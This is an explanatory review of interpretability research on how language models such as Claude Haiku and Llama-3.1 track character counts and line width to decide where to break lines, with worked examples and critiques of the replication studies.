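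The random head is a control for chance alignment. Each head works in far fewer dimensions than the residual stream has, and vectors are more likely to line up by chance in fewer dimensions. A random head in the same layer also compresses the probes but produces almost no alignment.

Even so, the comparison depends on probes. The best direction for reading a count may differ from the vector the model writes, and cosine similarity ignores vector length. The heads' behaviour on text provides a separate check. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much attention each boundary head gave the newline when fewer than 40 characters remained. Each head responded most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line, and the responses overlapped, as expected from the offsets in the weights.

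The QK circuit is also separate from the OV circuit, which copies information about the kind of separator. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the same comparison can therefore work when lines are separated by double newlines or vertical bars. Dunefsky and colleagues found a similar alignment in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, in heads that count down to a target length.

### How softmax hides false matches

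Because the curves ripple, the scores ripple too. If a head is set to respond at 8 characters remaining, its scores will have a second, lower peak at some greater distance. If the head's output followed the scores directly, the model could treat the middle of a line as its end. Gurnee and colleagues say that the softmax function makes Haiku robust to this interference.

Softmax takes the exponential of each score before dividing up the attention, so modest differences in score become large differences in attention. When the newline competes with one other token, its share is

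$$A = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_{\text{newline}}-s_{\text{other}})}} ,$$

with *e* here the usual base of exponentials. *AdaRoPE* (2026) uses this formula to analyse whether a single attention layer can detect that a token is within a certain range of distances. To get a share of at least $1-\varepsilon$, a token's score must lead by $\ln((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$. A lead of 4.6 is enough for 99% of the attention, and trailing by 4.6 leaves only 1%.

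The following example applies this to an invented head with an offset of 8 characters and *T* = 150. Another token has a fixed score of 0.5, and the head multiplies all scores by 10 before the softmax.

| Characters remaining | Score, one frequency | Attention to newline | Score, three frequencies | Attention to newline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | 99% | 1.00 | 99% |
| 13 | 0.98 | 99% | 0.90 | 98% |
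| 20 | 0.88 | 98% | 0.49 | 48% |
| 28 | 0.67 | 84% | −0.08 | 0.3% |
| 43 | 0.10 | 2% | −0.39 | 0.01% |
| 58 | −0.50 | Under 0.01% | 0.00 | 0.7% |

The three-frequency score rises again between 43 and 58 characters remaining, but attention rises only to 0.7%, so the false match has almost no effect on the head's output. The table also shows the benefit of the faster waves, since with only one frequency the head still gives the newline 84% of its attention when 28 characters remain.

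Softmax can suppress the false match only because another token has a score between the true peak and the false one. If the newline were the only token, it would get all the attention at every distance. A boundary head therefore needs another token to attend to in the middle of a line, much as the counting heads use the newline as a sink near the start of one. The scores in Haiku may ripple more or less than in this example, which would change how far the true match scores above the false one.

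### Why one boundary head isn't enough

The invented head has a serious weakness. It gives the newline 99% of its attention when 8 characters remain and 98% when 13 remain. "Aluminum" and its full stop need 10, so they fit in the second case but not the first, yet the head barely distinguishes the two. Any smooth peak is flat at the top, so a head is least sensitive to small changes in distance where it responds most.

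A head can also respond about equally on either side of its peak. In Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found that head 0 produces similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. A head whose response peaked near 11 would do this, because 5 and 17 are both six away from 11. The output of such a head moves out along a line as the number of characters remaining nears the peak, then comes back along the same line.

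A second head with a different offset resolves the ambiguity. Suppose one head peaks at 11 characters remaining and another at 5. The first can't distinguish 5 from 17, but the second can, because 5 is its peak and 17 is 12 characters away. The second head has its own ambiguous pairs, such as 2 and 8, but the first head can distinguish those.

Haiku has several boundary heads in the same layer, with different offsets. The researchers plotted the outputs of three of them in the first two principal components of the characters-remaining representation, which hold 92% of its variance. Each head's output changes most over a different range:

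| Head | Characters remaining over which its output changes most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| 1 | 10–20 |
| 2 | 5–15 |

Head 0's output is flat between 10 and 15 characters remaining and changes on either side, consistent with a peak there. The outputs of heads 1 and 2 vary within that range. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the sum of the three is a two-dimensional curve along which the numbers of characters remaining are evenly spaced.

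Each boundary head's output is nearly straight, for the same reason as the outputs of the layer 0 counting heads, so a curve requires several heads. Gurnee and colleagues say that after finding one boundary head, they correctly predicted that others must exist to provide the curvature. This is good evidence for the geometric account, because they used it to predict something they had not yet seen.

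The researchers compare the arrangement to stereoscopic vision, in which two slightly different views give a sense of depth. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the heads usually come in sets of about three. Haiku has such sets in several layers, with similar relative offsets in each.

#### Heads that turn the other way

Some boundary heads have offsets that look less useful at first. Of the three heads Gurnee and colleagues show, one aligns each count with greater widths, as the derivation requires for an early warning. Another aligns equal counts and widths, and the third aligns each count with smaller widths. In plots of the first three components, the two heads with offsets twist the curves in opposite directions.

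A head that matches counts with smaller widths responds most when the line is already longer than the width. This shouldn't happen in correctly wrapped text if the width is known exactly, but the head could still be useful. Because its peak lies beyond the end of the line, its response keeps rising over the last few characters, without the flat stretch of a head that peaks earlier. The stored width may also be too low. In the Gettysburg passage, for example, the second line reaches 40 characters after a first line of only 34. Either possibility could explain the third head, but its offset alone isn't enough to tell which, if either, is right.

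### The representation of characters remaining

The boundary heads' combined output activates a family of features that represent the number of characters remaining in the line. These features appear about a third of the way through the model. Each is active over its own range of remaining characters, regardless of the next word's length. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to boundary cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular distance from a wall.

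The curve behind these features needs only two main dimensions, compared with six for the character count, which covers a much larger range. The model has little use for a precise estimate when the end of the line is far away.

To test whether Haiku uses this two-dimensional subspace, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the two experiments they had run on the character count. When they removed the subspace, loss rose substantially only where the next token was a newline. Then, at the end of the aluminum prompt, they replaced the mean activation for 8 characters remaining, the true number, with the means for other numbers. If Haiku relies on this quantity, it should break the line when 9 or fewer characters remain and write the word when 10 or more remain. The substitution changed the probability of a newline even though the text stayed the same.

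The patching result is informative because it changes the outcome of the comparison without changing the count or the line width. But it has a weakness that the count experiment largely avoids. When only two or three characters remain, the next token is nearly always a newline, so the mean activation for those distances could include signs that the model is already preparing to break the line. Those signs could make a newline more likely when the activation is added. This is less of a concern because the boundary features are active before the model accounts for the next word's length, but the experiment covers only one prompt.

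These tests show that later layers depend on the characters-remaining subspace, but not directly that the rotation produces the information in it. Researchers could test that by editing the QK maps of the boundary heads to increase every offset by five characters. With 13 characters remaining, the heads would then respond as they normally do with 8. If the account is right, Haiku should start breaking lines about five characters too early at every line width.

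## How the model decides whether the next word fits

With 8 characters remaining, Haiku should write "tin" but break the line before "aluminum". The boundary heads can't distinguish these cases, because they measure only the space left on the line. Later layers have to compare that space with the length of a word that isn't in the text yet. A model doesn't need this step for the random strings that Dunefsky and colleagues studied, because those strings end at the target length whatever comes next.

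When the correct next token is a newline, the next word is two tokens away. At "called", for example, the next token is the newline, and "aluminum" comes after it. Some evidence suggests that models hold information this far ahead. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models represent the remaining length of their responses, cites earlier work that predicted several later tokens from a single activation vector.

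### Features that promote or suppress a newline

In the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, one late feature combines information about the space left on the line and the planned word. This feature influences the prediction more than any other in the graph, raising the probability of a newline and lowering that of "aluminum". Its two strongest inputs are a feature for predicting "aluminum" and a feature for an approaching line boundary.

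Gurnee and colleagues call this late feature a break predictor. They plotted the average activity of this feature and two others against the characters remaining and the length of the next token. The boundary feature is active near the end of a line, regardless of the next token's length. The break predictor is active only when the next token is too long for the space. The third feature, a break suppressor, is active when the next token only just fits, and it lowers the probability of a newline. Haiku has families of both break predictors and break suppressors.

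Suppressors are presumably useful because newlines are common near the end of a line. A model that relied only on its distance from the boundary would often break the line before a short word that still fit. In the middle of a line, a newline is unlikely, so there is little to suppress.

Some features in both families also lower the probability of longer tokens in general. The researchers explain that even if Haiku predicts the wrong word, the right one still has to fit on the line. For example, a suppressor active before "tin" could make both a newline and a long alternative less likely.

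### One plane separates the two decisions

Unlike the character count and the line width, the space left on the line and the predicted length of the next word are both available at the current token. An MLP can read a weighted sum of directions there, so it can subtract one quantity from the other directly if the model stores them in different directions.

Gurnee and colleagues examined how Haiku stores the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next token. They took activations from about 90% of the way through the model and averaged them separately for each value of the two quantities, from 1 to 15. PCA showed that the two sets of averages lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces and that each set forms a curve that bends only moderately.

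They then added every vector for the space to every vector for the length. If $u_r$ is the vector for *r* characters remaining and $v_\ell$ is the vector for a next token of length $\ell$, each pair gives the point

$$x(r,\ell) = u_r + v_\ell .$$

A single plane separates the points where the token fits from those where it doesn't.

A flat version shows why this works. Suppose that the space moves a point one unit to the right per character, and the length moves it one unit up. With 8 characters remaining and 10 needed, "aluminum" and its full stop are at (8, 10). "Tin" needs 4 characters with its space, so it is at (8, 4). The diagonal $\ell = r$ runs between them:

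| Characters needed | 6 remaining | 8 remaining | 10 remaining | 12 remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Write | Write ("tin") | Write | Write |
| 8 | Break | Write | Write | Write |
| 10 | Break | Break ("aluminum") | Write | Write |
| 12 | Break | Break | Break | Write |

The rule is to break the line when the length of the next word, $\ell$, is greater than the remaining space, $r$, or $\ell - r > 0$. Gurnee and colleagues give the condition for a break as $i - j \ge 0$, where *i* is the number of characters remaining and *j* is the length of the next token. That would break the line whenever the word fitted, so the sign appears to be reversed. Their verbal description of the break predictors agrees with the rule.

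The two directions don't have to be perpendicular for this to work. If they meet at an angle $\varphi$, a point's distance from the dividing line is

$$|\ell - r|\,\sin\frac{\varphi}{2} .$$

For "aluminum", which is two characters too long, the distance is 1.4 units when the two directions are 90 degrees apart but only 0.5 when they are 30 degrees apart, and at 0.5 a little noise could reverse the decision. Opposite directions would give the largest distance, 2 units, but the model could then recover only the difference between the two numbers. With perpendicular directions, the distance is slightly smaller, but the model can recover both numbers.

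One weakness of this evidence is that the researchers constructed the points by adding averages. They justify this by noting that both sets are averages over the same data, centred on zero. But adding them assumes that the remaining space affects the activation in the same way whatever the next word is. Break predictors depend on the combination of the two, so real activations may contain something that the sums leave out. The averages are also taken at 90% depth, where they may already reflect part of the decision.

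The researchers also did not test the plane by intervening on it. Their patching experiment changed only the number of characters remaining, one of the two quantities the model compares. A matching experiment would hold that number fixed and replace the vector for a long next token with the vector for a short one. If the account is right, a newline should become less likely.

### How well the plane predicts real line breaks

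Gurnee and colleagues tested how well the plane predicted, on activations from real text, whether the next token should be a newline. It achieved an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.91. This means that a randomly chosen position where the line should break has a 91% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen position where it shouldn't. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

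This is a good result for such a simple classifier, but AUC doesn't involve choosing a cut-off, so it doesn't mean that 91% of the decisions are correct. Including many positions from the middle of a line in the test would raise the score, because they are easy to classify.

The researchers attribute the errors to the classifier using only three dimensions of the activation and to Haiku sometimes mispredicting the next word. If Haiku predicts "tin" but the next word in the text is "aluminum", the plane may correctly show that the predicted word fits, even though the correct prediction was a newline. Scoring the plane against Haiku's own line-break predictions would help separate these two causes.

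Wrong predictions also affect the averages used to find the plane. The researchers grouped activations by the length of the true next token, ignoring newlines, so an activation where Haiku predicted a different word could end up in the wrong group. This would make the averages for different lengths more similar, but it is unlikely to explain why length and space lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces.

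Llama-3.1-8B often breaks lines before a word that would have fitted. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* recorded the first newline the model predicted in each test case and found that 33.9% came too early, although most errors were close to the target width. The model can make this mistake at every token in a line, so its error rate per token is much lower. The mistakes could come from a wrong count, width or next word, and the test doesn't show which. T-Tech's accuracy figures don't capture these mistakes because they cover only positions where a newline was due.

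### Words of several tokens

The plane compares the space left on the line with the length of the next token, but the line break should depend on the length of the whole next word. If the tokenizer split "aluminum" into "alum" and "inum", "alum" and the space before it would take 5 of the 8 characters left. A model that checked only this token would write it, leaving 3 characters for the last four letters and no acceptable place to break.

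Haiku predicts newlines too well to be making this mistake often. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the plane is only a partial explanation and that the model must have another mechanism for handling words of several tokens, but they could not find it.

Haiku's vocabulary includes markers that have no width, such as one showing that the next token starts with a capital. A marker always fits on the line, but it has to stay next to its word, so if "Aluminum" is too long, the newline must come before the marker. The researchers found that break predictors are sometimes active in this situation, so in at least some cases Haiku takes account of the length of a token beyond the next one.

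It is less clear how far ahead a model can predict. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes on three models to predict the token *k* places ahead in ordinary text. Accuracy fell steadily as *k* increased, and at eight tokens ahead the probes were not clearly better than a baseline that used only token frequency. Most words are much shorter than eight tokens, and the end of a word is usually easier to predict than the words after it, so the result doesn't rule out that models know the length of a whole word in advance. The lengths of long names and technical terms may be harder to predict.

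Researchers could investigate this in Haiku by looking at positions just before multi-token words. If the length subspace there tracked the whole word's length instead of its first token's, the same plane could handle these words too.

Punctuation causes a similar problem. If 9 characters remained, a space and "aluminum" would fit but the full stop would not, so the line should break before the word. A comparison that left out the full stop would get this case wrong. Gurnee and colleagues also did not study special cases such as markdown links and footnotes in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

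### When several words are plausible

A model rarely knows for certain what the next word will be. If it knew the line width and the character count exactly, it could make the best prediction by working out how likely each word would be without a limit, then giving the newline the combined probability of all the words that don't fit:

$$P(\text{newline}) = \sum_{w:\ \ell_w > r} P_0(w),$$

where $P_0(w)$ is the probability of word *w* without the limit and $\ell_w$ is the number of characters it needs. Words that fit would keep their original probabilities.

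Weighing all the possible next words by their probability can give a different answer from checking only the most likely one. Suppose 8 characters remain on the line, and the model gives a 40% chance to a word that needs 4 characters and 30% each to words that need 10 and 12. The newline should have a probability of 60%, because the two longer words don't fit. A model that checked only the most likely word would give that word a higher probability than the newline, because it fits.

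Haiku doesn't appear to redistribute probability in this way. Gurnee and colleagues compared its predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without newlines, and found them quite different. If Haiku had only moved the probability of overlong words to the newline, the words that fit would have been equally likely in both versions. However, removing the newlines also makes the text look less like a wrapped document, which could change the predictions for other reasons. The comparison is good evidence against an exact transfer, but Haiku could still do something similar less precisely, and the features that make long tokens less likely would contribute to that.

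The researchers did not study how Haiku handles several plausible words of different lengths, or how it allows for uncertainty in its count. The activation may mix the candidates' lengths in proportion to their probabilities, so that the plane compares the remaining space with an average length. This would sometimes give the wrong result. If 8 characters remained and the candidates were a 5-character word at 70% and a 20-character word at 30%, the average would be 9.5 characters. Because that is more than 8, the plane would favour a newline, which should have a probability of only 30%.

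### What an early break shows about the next word

After a line break, the same comparison narrows down the next word, which must have at least as many characters as were left unused on the previous line.

The aluminum line ends eight characters short of the intended width, so the next word must have at least eight characters. This rules out "tin" but allows "aluminum", which has exactly eight. After a line that fills the whole width, the next word can be any length, so the second line of the Gettysburg passage can be followed by "a".

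Haiku's early-break features, which record the unused space, could supply this information, but the constraint holds only when the writer broke the line because the next word did not fit. The last line of a paragraph may leave 30 characters unused, and the next paragraph can still begin with "A". Haiku would have to distinguish these cases to use the features well, and Gurnee and colleagues did not test whether it does. They inferred the features' purpose from when the features are active. Removing the features after a wrapped line that ended early would test that interpretation. If it is right, words too short to have caused the break should become more likely.

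## Whether other models and other tasks use the same mechanism

Other models could have only part of Haiku's mechanism. A model might store the character count on a curve but compare it with the line width in some other way. Or it might make the same kind of comparison to keep track of words or table cells instead of characters.

### Which open-weight models can break lines

Sinii and Balagansky, researchers at T-Tech, tried to reproduce the Haiku findings in open-weight models. They took 1,000 web documents without newlines and wrapped them at 150 characters, keeping only those long enough to fill ten lines. Wherever a line should end, they checked whether the model's top prediction was a newline. Some tokenizers merge newlines with spaces or other characters, so the researchers counted any token containing a newline as correct. This makes the models easier to compare fairly, but it also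 counts a double newline as correct, even though a double newline usually ends a paragraph.

The GPT-2 models scored between 12.3% and 19.7%, Gemma-2-9B scored 77.9%, and Qwen3-8B scored 62.5%. In the Pythia family, accuracy rose from 36.1% at 160 million parameters to 63.8% at 410 million. The largest GPT-2 model has about 1.5 billion parameters but did far worse than the 410-million-parameter Pythia, so size alone can't explain the differences.

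T-Tech attributes the difference to the amount of wrapped text in the models' training data. This is plausible, because Pythia's training data includes emails, source code and court opinions, while GPT-2's came from web pages. But the two families also have different tokenizers and encode token positions differently. Training the same model with and without fixed-width text would be a cleaner test.

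The scores may also understate what some of these models can do, because 150 characters is about twice the usual width of wrapped email. Even the 70-million-parameter Pythia predicts some newlines in natural text, so Pythia-160m might do better than 36.1% at a more common width.

### The curve in open-weight models

T-Tech then trained a linear regression at each layer of seven models to predict the character count. For each model, the table shows the layer where the regression worked best and how much of the variation among that layer's mean vectors the top three principal components explain.

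| Model | Newline accuracy | Best layer | R² at that layer | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not given | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% (whole family) | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
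| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (whole family) | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

For counts spread evenly up to 150, an R² of 0.868 means a typical error of about 16 characters, compared with about 5 for the regression on Haiku. Some of this gap may come from the test itself, since *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* reports an R² of 0.86 and T-Tech found 0.791 at the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

R² is also a poor indicator of how well a model breaks lines. It is slightly higher for Pythia-160m than for Pythia-410m, although Pythia-410m predicts newlines far more accurately. It is low for Gemma-3-4B, although every Gemma-3 model tested predicts most newlines correctly. This may be because Gemma-3-4B's curve is nearly a closed loop, which a linear regression fits poorly.

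#### How these curves differ from Haiku's

In all seven models, the count is easiest to read somewhere between layers 3 and 18. T-Tech contrasts this with Haiku, where the R² was already 0.985 after two layers. Haiku's early accuracy is better evidence of a difference than the layer where its count is clearest. Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku's probes kept getting sharper over the first four layers, so its count may also be clearest later than layer 2.

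The curves in the open-weight models also need fewer dimensions. Three components explain at least 93.9% of the variance in every model except GPT-2, while Haiku needs six to reach 95%. In Llama-3.1-8B, two of the three components trace a rotation and the third rises almost steadily with the count, so the curve is close to a plain helix. If the capacity argument is right, a curve with fewer fast waves should separate neighbouring counts less well, and the open-weight models' larger probe errors are consistent with this.

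The percentages alone are weak evidence of a special structure because PCA produces waves even from a random path, as *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) also notes. Three components would explain about 83% of the variance in such a path, more than they explain in GPT-2.

#### About one turn per line

T-Tech's straight-line fit to the angle of the count curve also gives the number of characters in a full turn: 154.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, 154.2 for Qwen3-8B and 155.1 for Gemma-2-9B. (T-Tech labels these periods as tokens, but the positions are in characters. A period of 155 tokens would be about 700 characters.)

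The curve therefore makes roughly one turn over a 150-character line. A period of 154.7 characters implies a turn of about 350 degrees over the line, while Llama's average of 1.94 degrees per character adds up to about 290. Both figures can be right if the angle changes more slowly near the ends of the line.

T-Tech used only one text width, and PCA tends to produce waves that fit whatever range of data it is given, so the results don't show that the models adjusted their curves to the width. Wrapping the same documents at 80 characters would help test this. If a model's curve doesn't depend on the width, counts up to 80 should cover only about half a turn.

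T-Tech also reports that the curve turns anticlockwise in Llama and Qwen but clockwise in Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2. This difference is not meaningful, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and flipping one component reverses the rotation. How consistently the curve turns is more informative. In Llama, 99.2% of the steps from one count to the next turn in the same direction, compared with 80.0% in Gemma-2-9B and 57.7% in GPT-2, which is not much above chance.

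#### Features along the curve

Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2 have public sparse autoencoders, so T-Tech could look for count features without training its own. It ranked features by how much their average activity varied with the count. In each model, the peaks of the top 20 features covered almost the whole line. One Llama feature peaks at around 62 characters and a Gemma feature at around 69. This resembles Haiku's family of features, though GPT-2's are less tidy and tend to peak near the ends of the line.

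The automatically generated descriptions of these features often did not mention position. As with Haiku's features, their role became clear only from plots of their activity against the true count.

T-Tech then projected the mean vectors onto the space spanned by the selected features. In Llama and Gemma-2-9B, the projected curve nearly matched the original in the first five components. This test is easier to pass than the one on Haiku, where Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the curve from the features' actual activity, because a projection can combine the features' directions in any way, including ways the autoencoder never produces.

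T-Tech's evidence about the curve is all correlational, and its researchers acknowledge this about their probes. The ablation in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* adds causal evidence that line breaking in Llama-3.1-8B depends on the count subspace.

### A countdown in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct

Besides storing the count on a curve, a model has to compare it with a target. Dunefsky and colleagues looked for this comparison in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using a task unrelated to line breaks. They prompted the model to write a sentence of a given length that ended in a specified word. To do this, the model has to compute how much of the sentence is left so that it can lead up to the final word in time.

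The researchers used patching to trace information about the target length through the model to layer 18. Three attention heads in that layer, L18H24, L18H28 and L18H30, compare the current position with the target. The researchers call them countdown heads, and their output carries an estimate of how much remains. Their role is much like that of Haiku's boundary heads.

#### Lengths that nobody states

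Dunefsky and colleagues tested lengths that the model has to infer, as it does with line width. They used strings of DNA letters and of base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. The model sees earlier strings of the same length and has to end the next one at that length. The strings are nearly random, so their content gives little help in predicting where they end.

The model stores the length of each finished string at its closing delimiter, as Haiku stores line lengths at newlines. The researchers found that the representations of these inferred lengths matched those of lengths stated in a prompt linearly, with an r² of 0.93 to 0.97. This helps explain how the same heads can serve both tasks, since they don't have to distinguish a length given in an instruction from one inferred from an example. But a linear match still allows one set of lengths to be shifted or stretched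 relative to the other, so the same key may not represent exactly the same length in both.

#### Matching keys and queries

If the heads work like Haiku's, the query at a given position should be most similar to the key for a particular target length. To test this for each head, Dunefsky and colleagues subtracted the average key from every key and the average query from every query, then measured the cosine similarity between the key for each target length and the query at each position.

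For L18H24 and L18H30, each target length matches best with the position roughly equal to it, so the similarity peaks as the string reaches its target. For L18H28, positions match slightly longer lengths, so the head responds earlier. Haiku's boundary heads also have different offsets. When plotted in three principal components, the keys and queries form two curves that lie alongside each other.

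The similarities also ring, which Dunefsky and colleagues connect to the ringing in Haiku. The ringing is weaker evidence than the alignment, because subtracting the average can produce a similar effect. For example, in a random path with its average removed, the similarity between the first point and later ones falls to about −0.6, then rises to −0.5 at the far end. But subtracting the average wouldn't make a key for length 20 match the query at position 20, so it can't explain the alignment.

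This is the best evidence that the comparison isn't unique to Haiku, since the model comes from a different company and the task is different. But two of the three researchers, Gurnee and Ameisen, also worked on the Haiku paper, so they knew what pattern to look for. The team also did not study line breaking in this model, so nobody has shown that the countdown heads respond to the width of wrapped text.

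### Looking for the countdown in ordinary text

Dunefsky and colleagues next wanted to know where else the model uses these heads. Instead of guessing at tasks, they searched a large amount of text for places where the heads seemed to be counting down:

1. They recorded the attention output of layer 18 while the model processed many sentences of known length.
2. For each distance from the end of a sentence, they averaged the output at that distance and subtracted the average at all other positions. The result is a probe for, say, "two words left".
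3. They ran the probes on 10,000 samples from the Pile, a public collection of training text, and on 5,000 conversations between people and chatbots.
4. They kept passages where a probe's score reached 1.0, used Claude Opus 4.6 to summarize and label them, and picked out interesting examples by hand.

The examples cover a wide range of text:

| Text | What determines the length |
|---|---|
| Tweets quoted in news articles | The usual limit of 280 characters |
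| DNA sequences | Earlier sequences of the same length |
| SHA-256 hashes (digital fingerprints of data) | Always 64 hexadecimal characters |
| Cells in plain-text tables | The width of cells in the previous row |
| A list of coin tosses | A number stated earlier in the response |
| A decimal rounded to about 15 digits | The requested precision |
| Haiku poems | Lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables |

The table cells are closest to line breaking, because the model has to infer a width from earlier rows and pad each cell to match. The tweets are more surprising because nothing in the text marks where the article stops and the tweet begins, so the model has to detect the tweet before it can apply the character limit.

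The tweets are also harder to interpret, because many stop well short of 280 characters. A high score at the end of a tweet could mean that the model has tracked its length, or only that the wording sounds final. Hashes and DNA don't have this problem, since their last few characters look like all the others.

On the poems, the probe didn't always behave like a simple countdown. Its score was highest at the newline after the second line but negative at the newline after the first. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest this may be because they made the probe from activations two words before the end of a sentence.

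The search shows how varied the uses might be, but not how common they are, because the researchers chose the examples by hand. The probes also read the combined output of every head in layer 18, so a high score need not come from the three countdown heads. Removing those heads and checking whether the model misjudged the ends of hashes or table cells would settle whether they are responsible. The DNA passages found in the search gave the researchers the idea for their controlled experiment on strings, where the predicted pattern appeared.

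### Rows, columns, brackets and indentation

Haiku seems to use similar curves for positions in a table. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 20 tables in markdown, a format that separates cells with vertical bars, and found features that were active on the bars of a particular row or column. In larger tables, the probes for row and column numbers showed ringing, and in three dimensions they traced the same baseball-seam shape seen in the simulation of points on a sphere. This is evidence that the shape isn't specific to characters. The researchers report only the representations, so it is unclear whether heads compare these curves as they compare count and width.

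In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for the same geometry in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They studied rows and columns in tables, the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code and the size of numbers. As in the Haiku study, they ran PCA on the average activation for each value.

They conclude that the finding partly generalizes. A single component explains more than 90% of the variance for column number and for bracket depth, which they describe as replicating Haiku's curve. But points that vary along one component lie close to a straight line, whereas Haiku's count curves through six dimensions. The result for brackets is weaker still. The average vectors for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical and only depth 0 is clearly different, which looks more like a representation of whether the text is inside brackets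 than a count of depth.

A nearly straight line for column number is consistent with the explanation of Haiku's curve. These tables have only nine columns and, under the capacity argument, a small range needs little curvature. Indentation is harder to explain this way, since it has only six levels but takes up two or three dimensions. Bassi and Tomar suggest that this is because indentation interacts with the structure of the code.

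They also suggest, more generally, that brackets and columns give simple shapes because a model can work out these values from the current token, while indentation and rows require information from elsewhere. This seems doubtful, because the same opening bracket can appear at any depth, and a vertical bar looks the same in column 2 as in column 7.

#### Do the heads twist these curves?

Bassi and Tomar also gave each attention head a "twist score". They measured the distances between all pairs of average vectors, passed the vectors through the head's $W_Q$, and measured the distances again. The score is 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of distances. For indentation, the highest score in any head was 0.803 in Qwen3-4B, and 0.214 and 0.331 in the two Gemma models. Qwen's high-scoring heads kept the indentation levels mostly in order, which Bassi and Tomar compare to what boundary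 heads do in Haiku.

However, the score doesn't measure the comparison found in Haiku. A rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so a head that used one to move every point along the curve would score zero. The score also ignores the keys, although a boundary head works by matching its queries to keys with an offset. The low scores in Gemma and high scores in Qwen are therefore not evidence about whether either model makes a Haiku-like comparison.

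In a patching experiment, Bassi and Tomar replaced a token's activation in the three main directions for each quantity with that of a token with a different value. For column number in Gemma-2-2B, this reduced a probe's accuracy from 92% to 18%, while changing three random directions made almost no difference. The information is clearly concentrated in a few directions. But as they point out, they measured the effect on a probe and not on the model's predictions, so the experiment can't show whether the model uses those directions.

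### When there is no fixed target

In every task so far, the text or the instructions set a target. A model answering a question usually has no such target, but its activations still contain an estimate of how much it has left to write. *How Much is Left?* trained linear probes to predict the number of tokens remaining in responses from Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B. The test material included school mathematics, trivia questions and simple instructions to count up or down. The probe beat the best constant guess in all 20 combinations of model and dataset.

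If models used one general signal for "how much remains", a probe trained on one kind of task should work on others. Probes trained on the counting instructions did not beat the constant guess on natural-language answers in any of 22 comparisons. Probes trained on natural-language answers beat it on the counting tasks in 10 of 18. The failures are evidence against a single direction shared by all the tasks, but they don't rule out a shared curve, because a linear probe fitted to one part of a curve can fail on another part.

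Adding the probe's direction to Llama's activations at layer 24 also changed the average length of its answers to the mathematics problems. The average ranged from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without the change. This evidence is less direct than the patching experiments on Haiku. The researchers did not test a random direction for comparison, and they leave open whether the model normally uses the estimate. The study also doesn't show attention heads comparing a position with a goal, so it is evidence that Llama represents a related quantity, not that it uses the same mechanism.

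### How much of the circuit has been replicated

The curve is the best-replicated part of the mechanism. T-Tech found it in models from several companies, and an independent group found nearly the same helix in Llama-3.1-8B. These curves have fewer dimensions than Haiku's, and the evidence for most of the models is correlational. Still, the curve is unlikely to be an accident of one model's training.

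The evidence for the countdown so far comes from only two models, Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, although Dunefsky and colleagues describe it as universal across models. The two models share a way of aligning a position with a target length. The position in Llama's sentences is a number of words, so the heads that produce it may work quite differently from Haiku's character-counting heads.

No one has replicated the whole circuit. That would require tracing how one open-weight model uses token lengths to count characters, compares the count with the line width, and decides whether the next word fits. The later peak in T-Tech's models is a reason to expect differences at the start of this process.

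The missing work can be done on publicly available models. Llama-3.1-8B would be a good candidate because researchers have already located its count subspace and shown that line breaking depends on it. They could train probes for line width at its newlines, pass the count and width probes through every head's QK circuit, and look for heads that match each count with a slightly greater width. Gurnee and colleagues have published attribution graphs of a line-breaking prompt for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B, which could show where to start looking in those models.

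## What counting shares with the representation of numbers in arithmetic

Language models also store ordinary numbers on curves. In a prompt such as "27 + 15 =", the vectors at the two number tokens lie on a shape like a helix, and the model seems to find the sum by combining angles. Haiku also uses angles to compare the character count with the line width, which raises the question of whether models count characters with the same mechanisms they use for arithmetic.

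### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave three open-weight models every problem *a* + *b* with *a* and *b* from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. Each number from 0 to 99 is a single token in all three models, so a model can look up its value directly, whereas it has to compute a character count by addition.

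To see how GPT-J stores numbers, the researchers ran it on every number from 0 to 360 and took the Fourier transform of the residual stream after the first layer. This measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each period. There were peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the first principal component also rose almost steadily with the number. They combined the two findings in one formula for the vector of a number *a*:

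$$h(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]^{\top}$$

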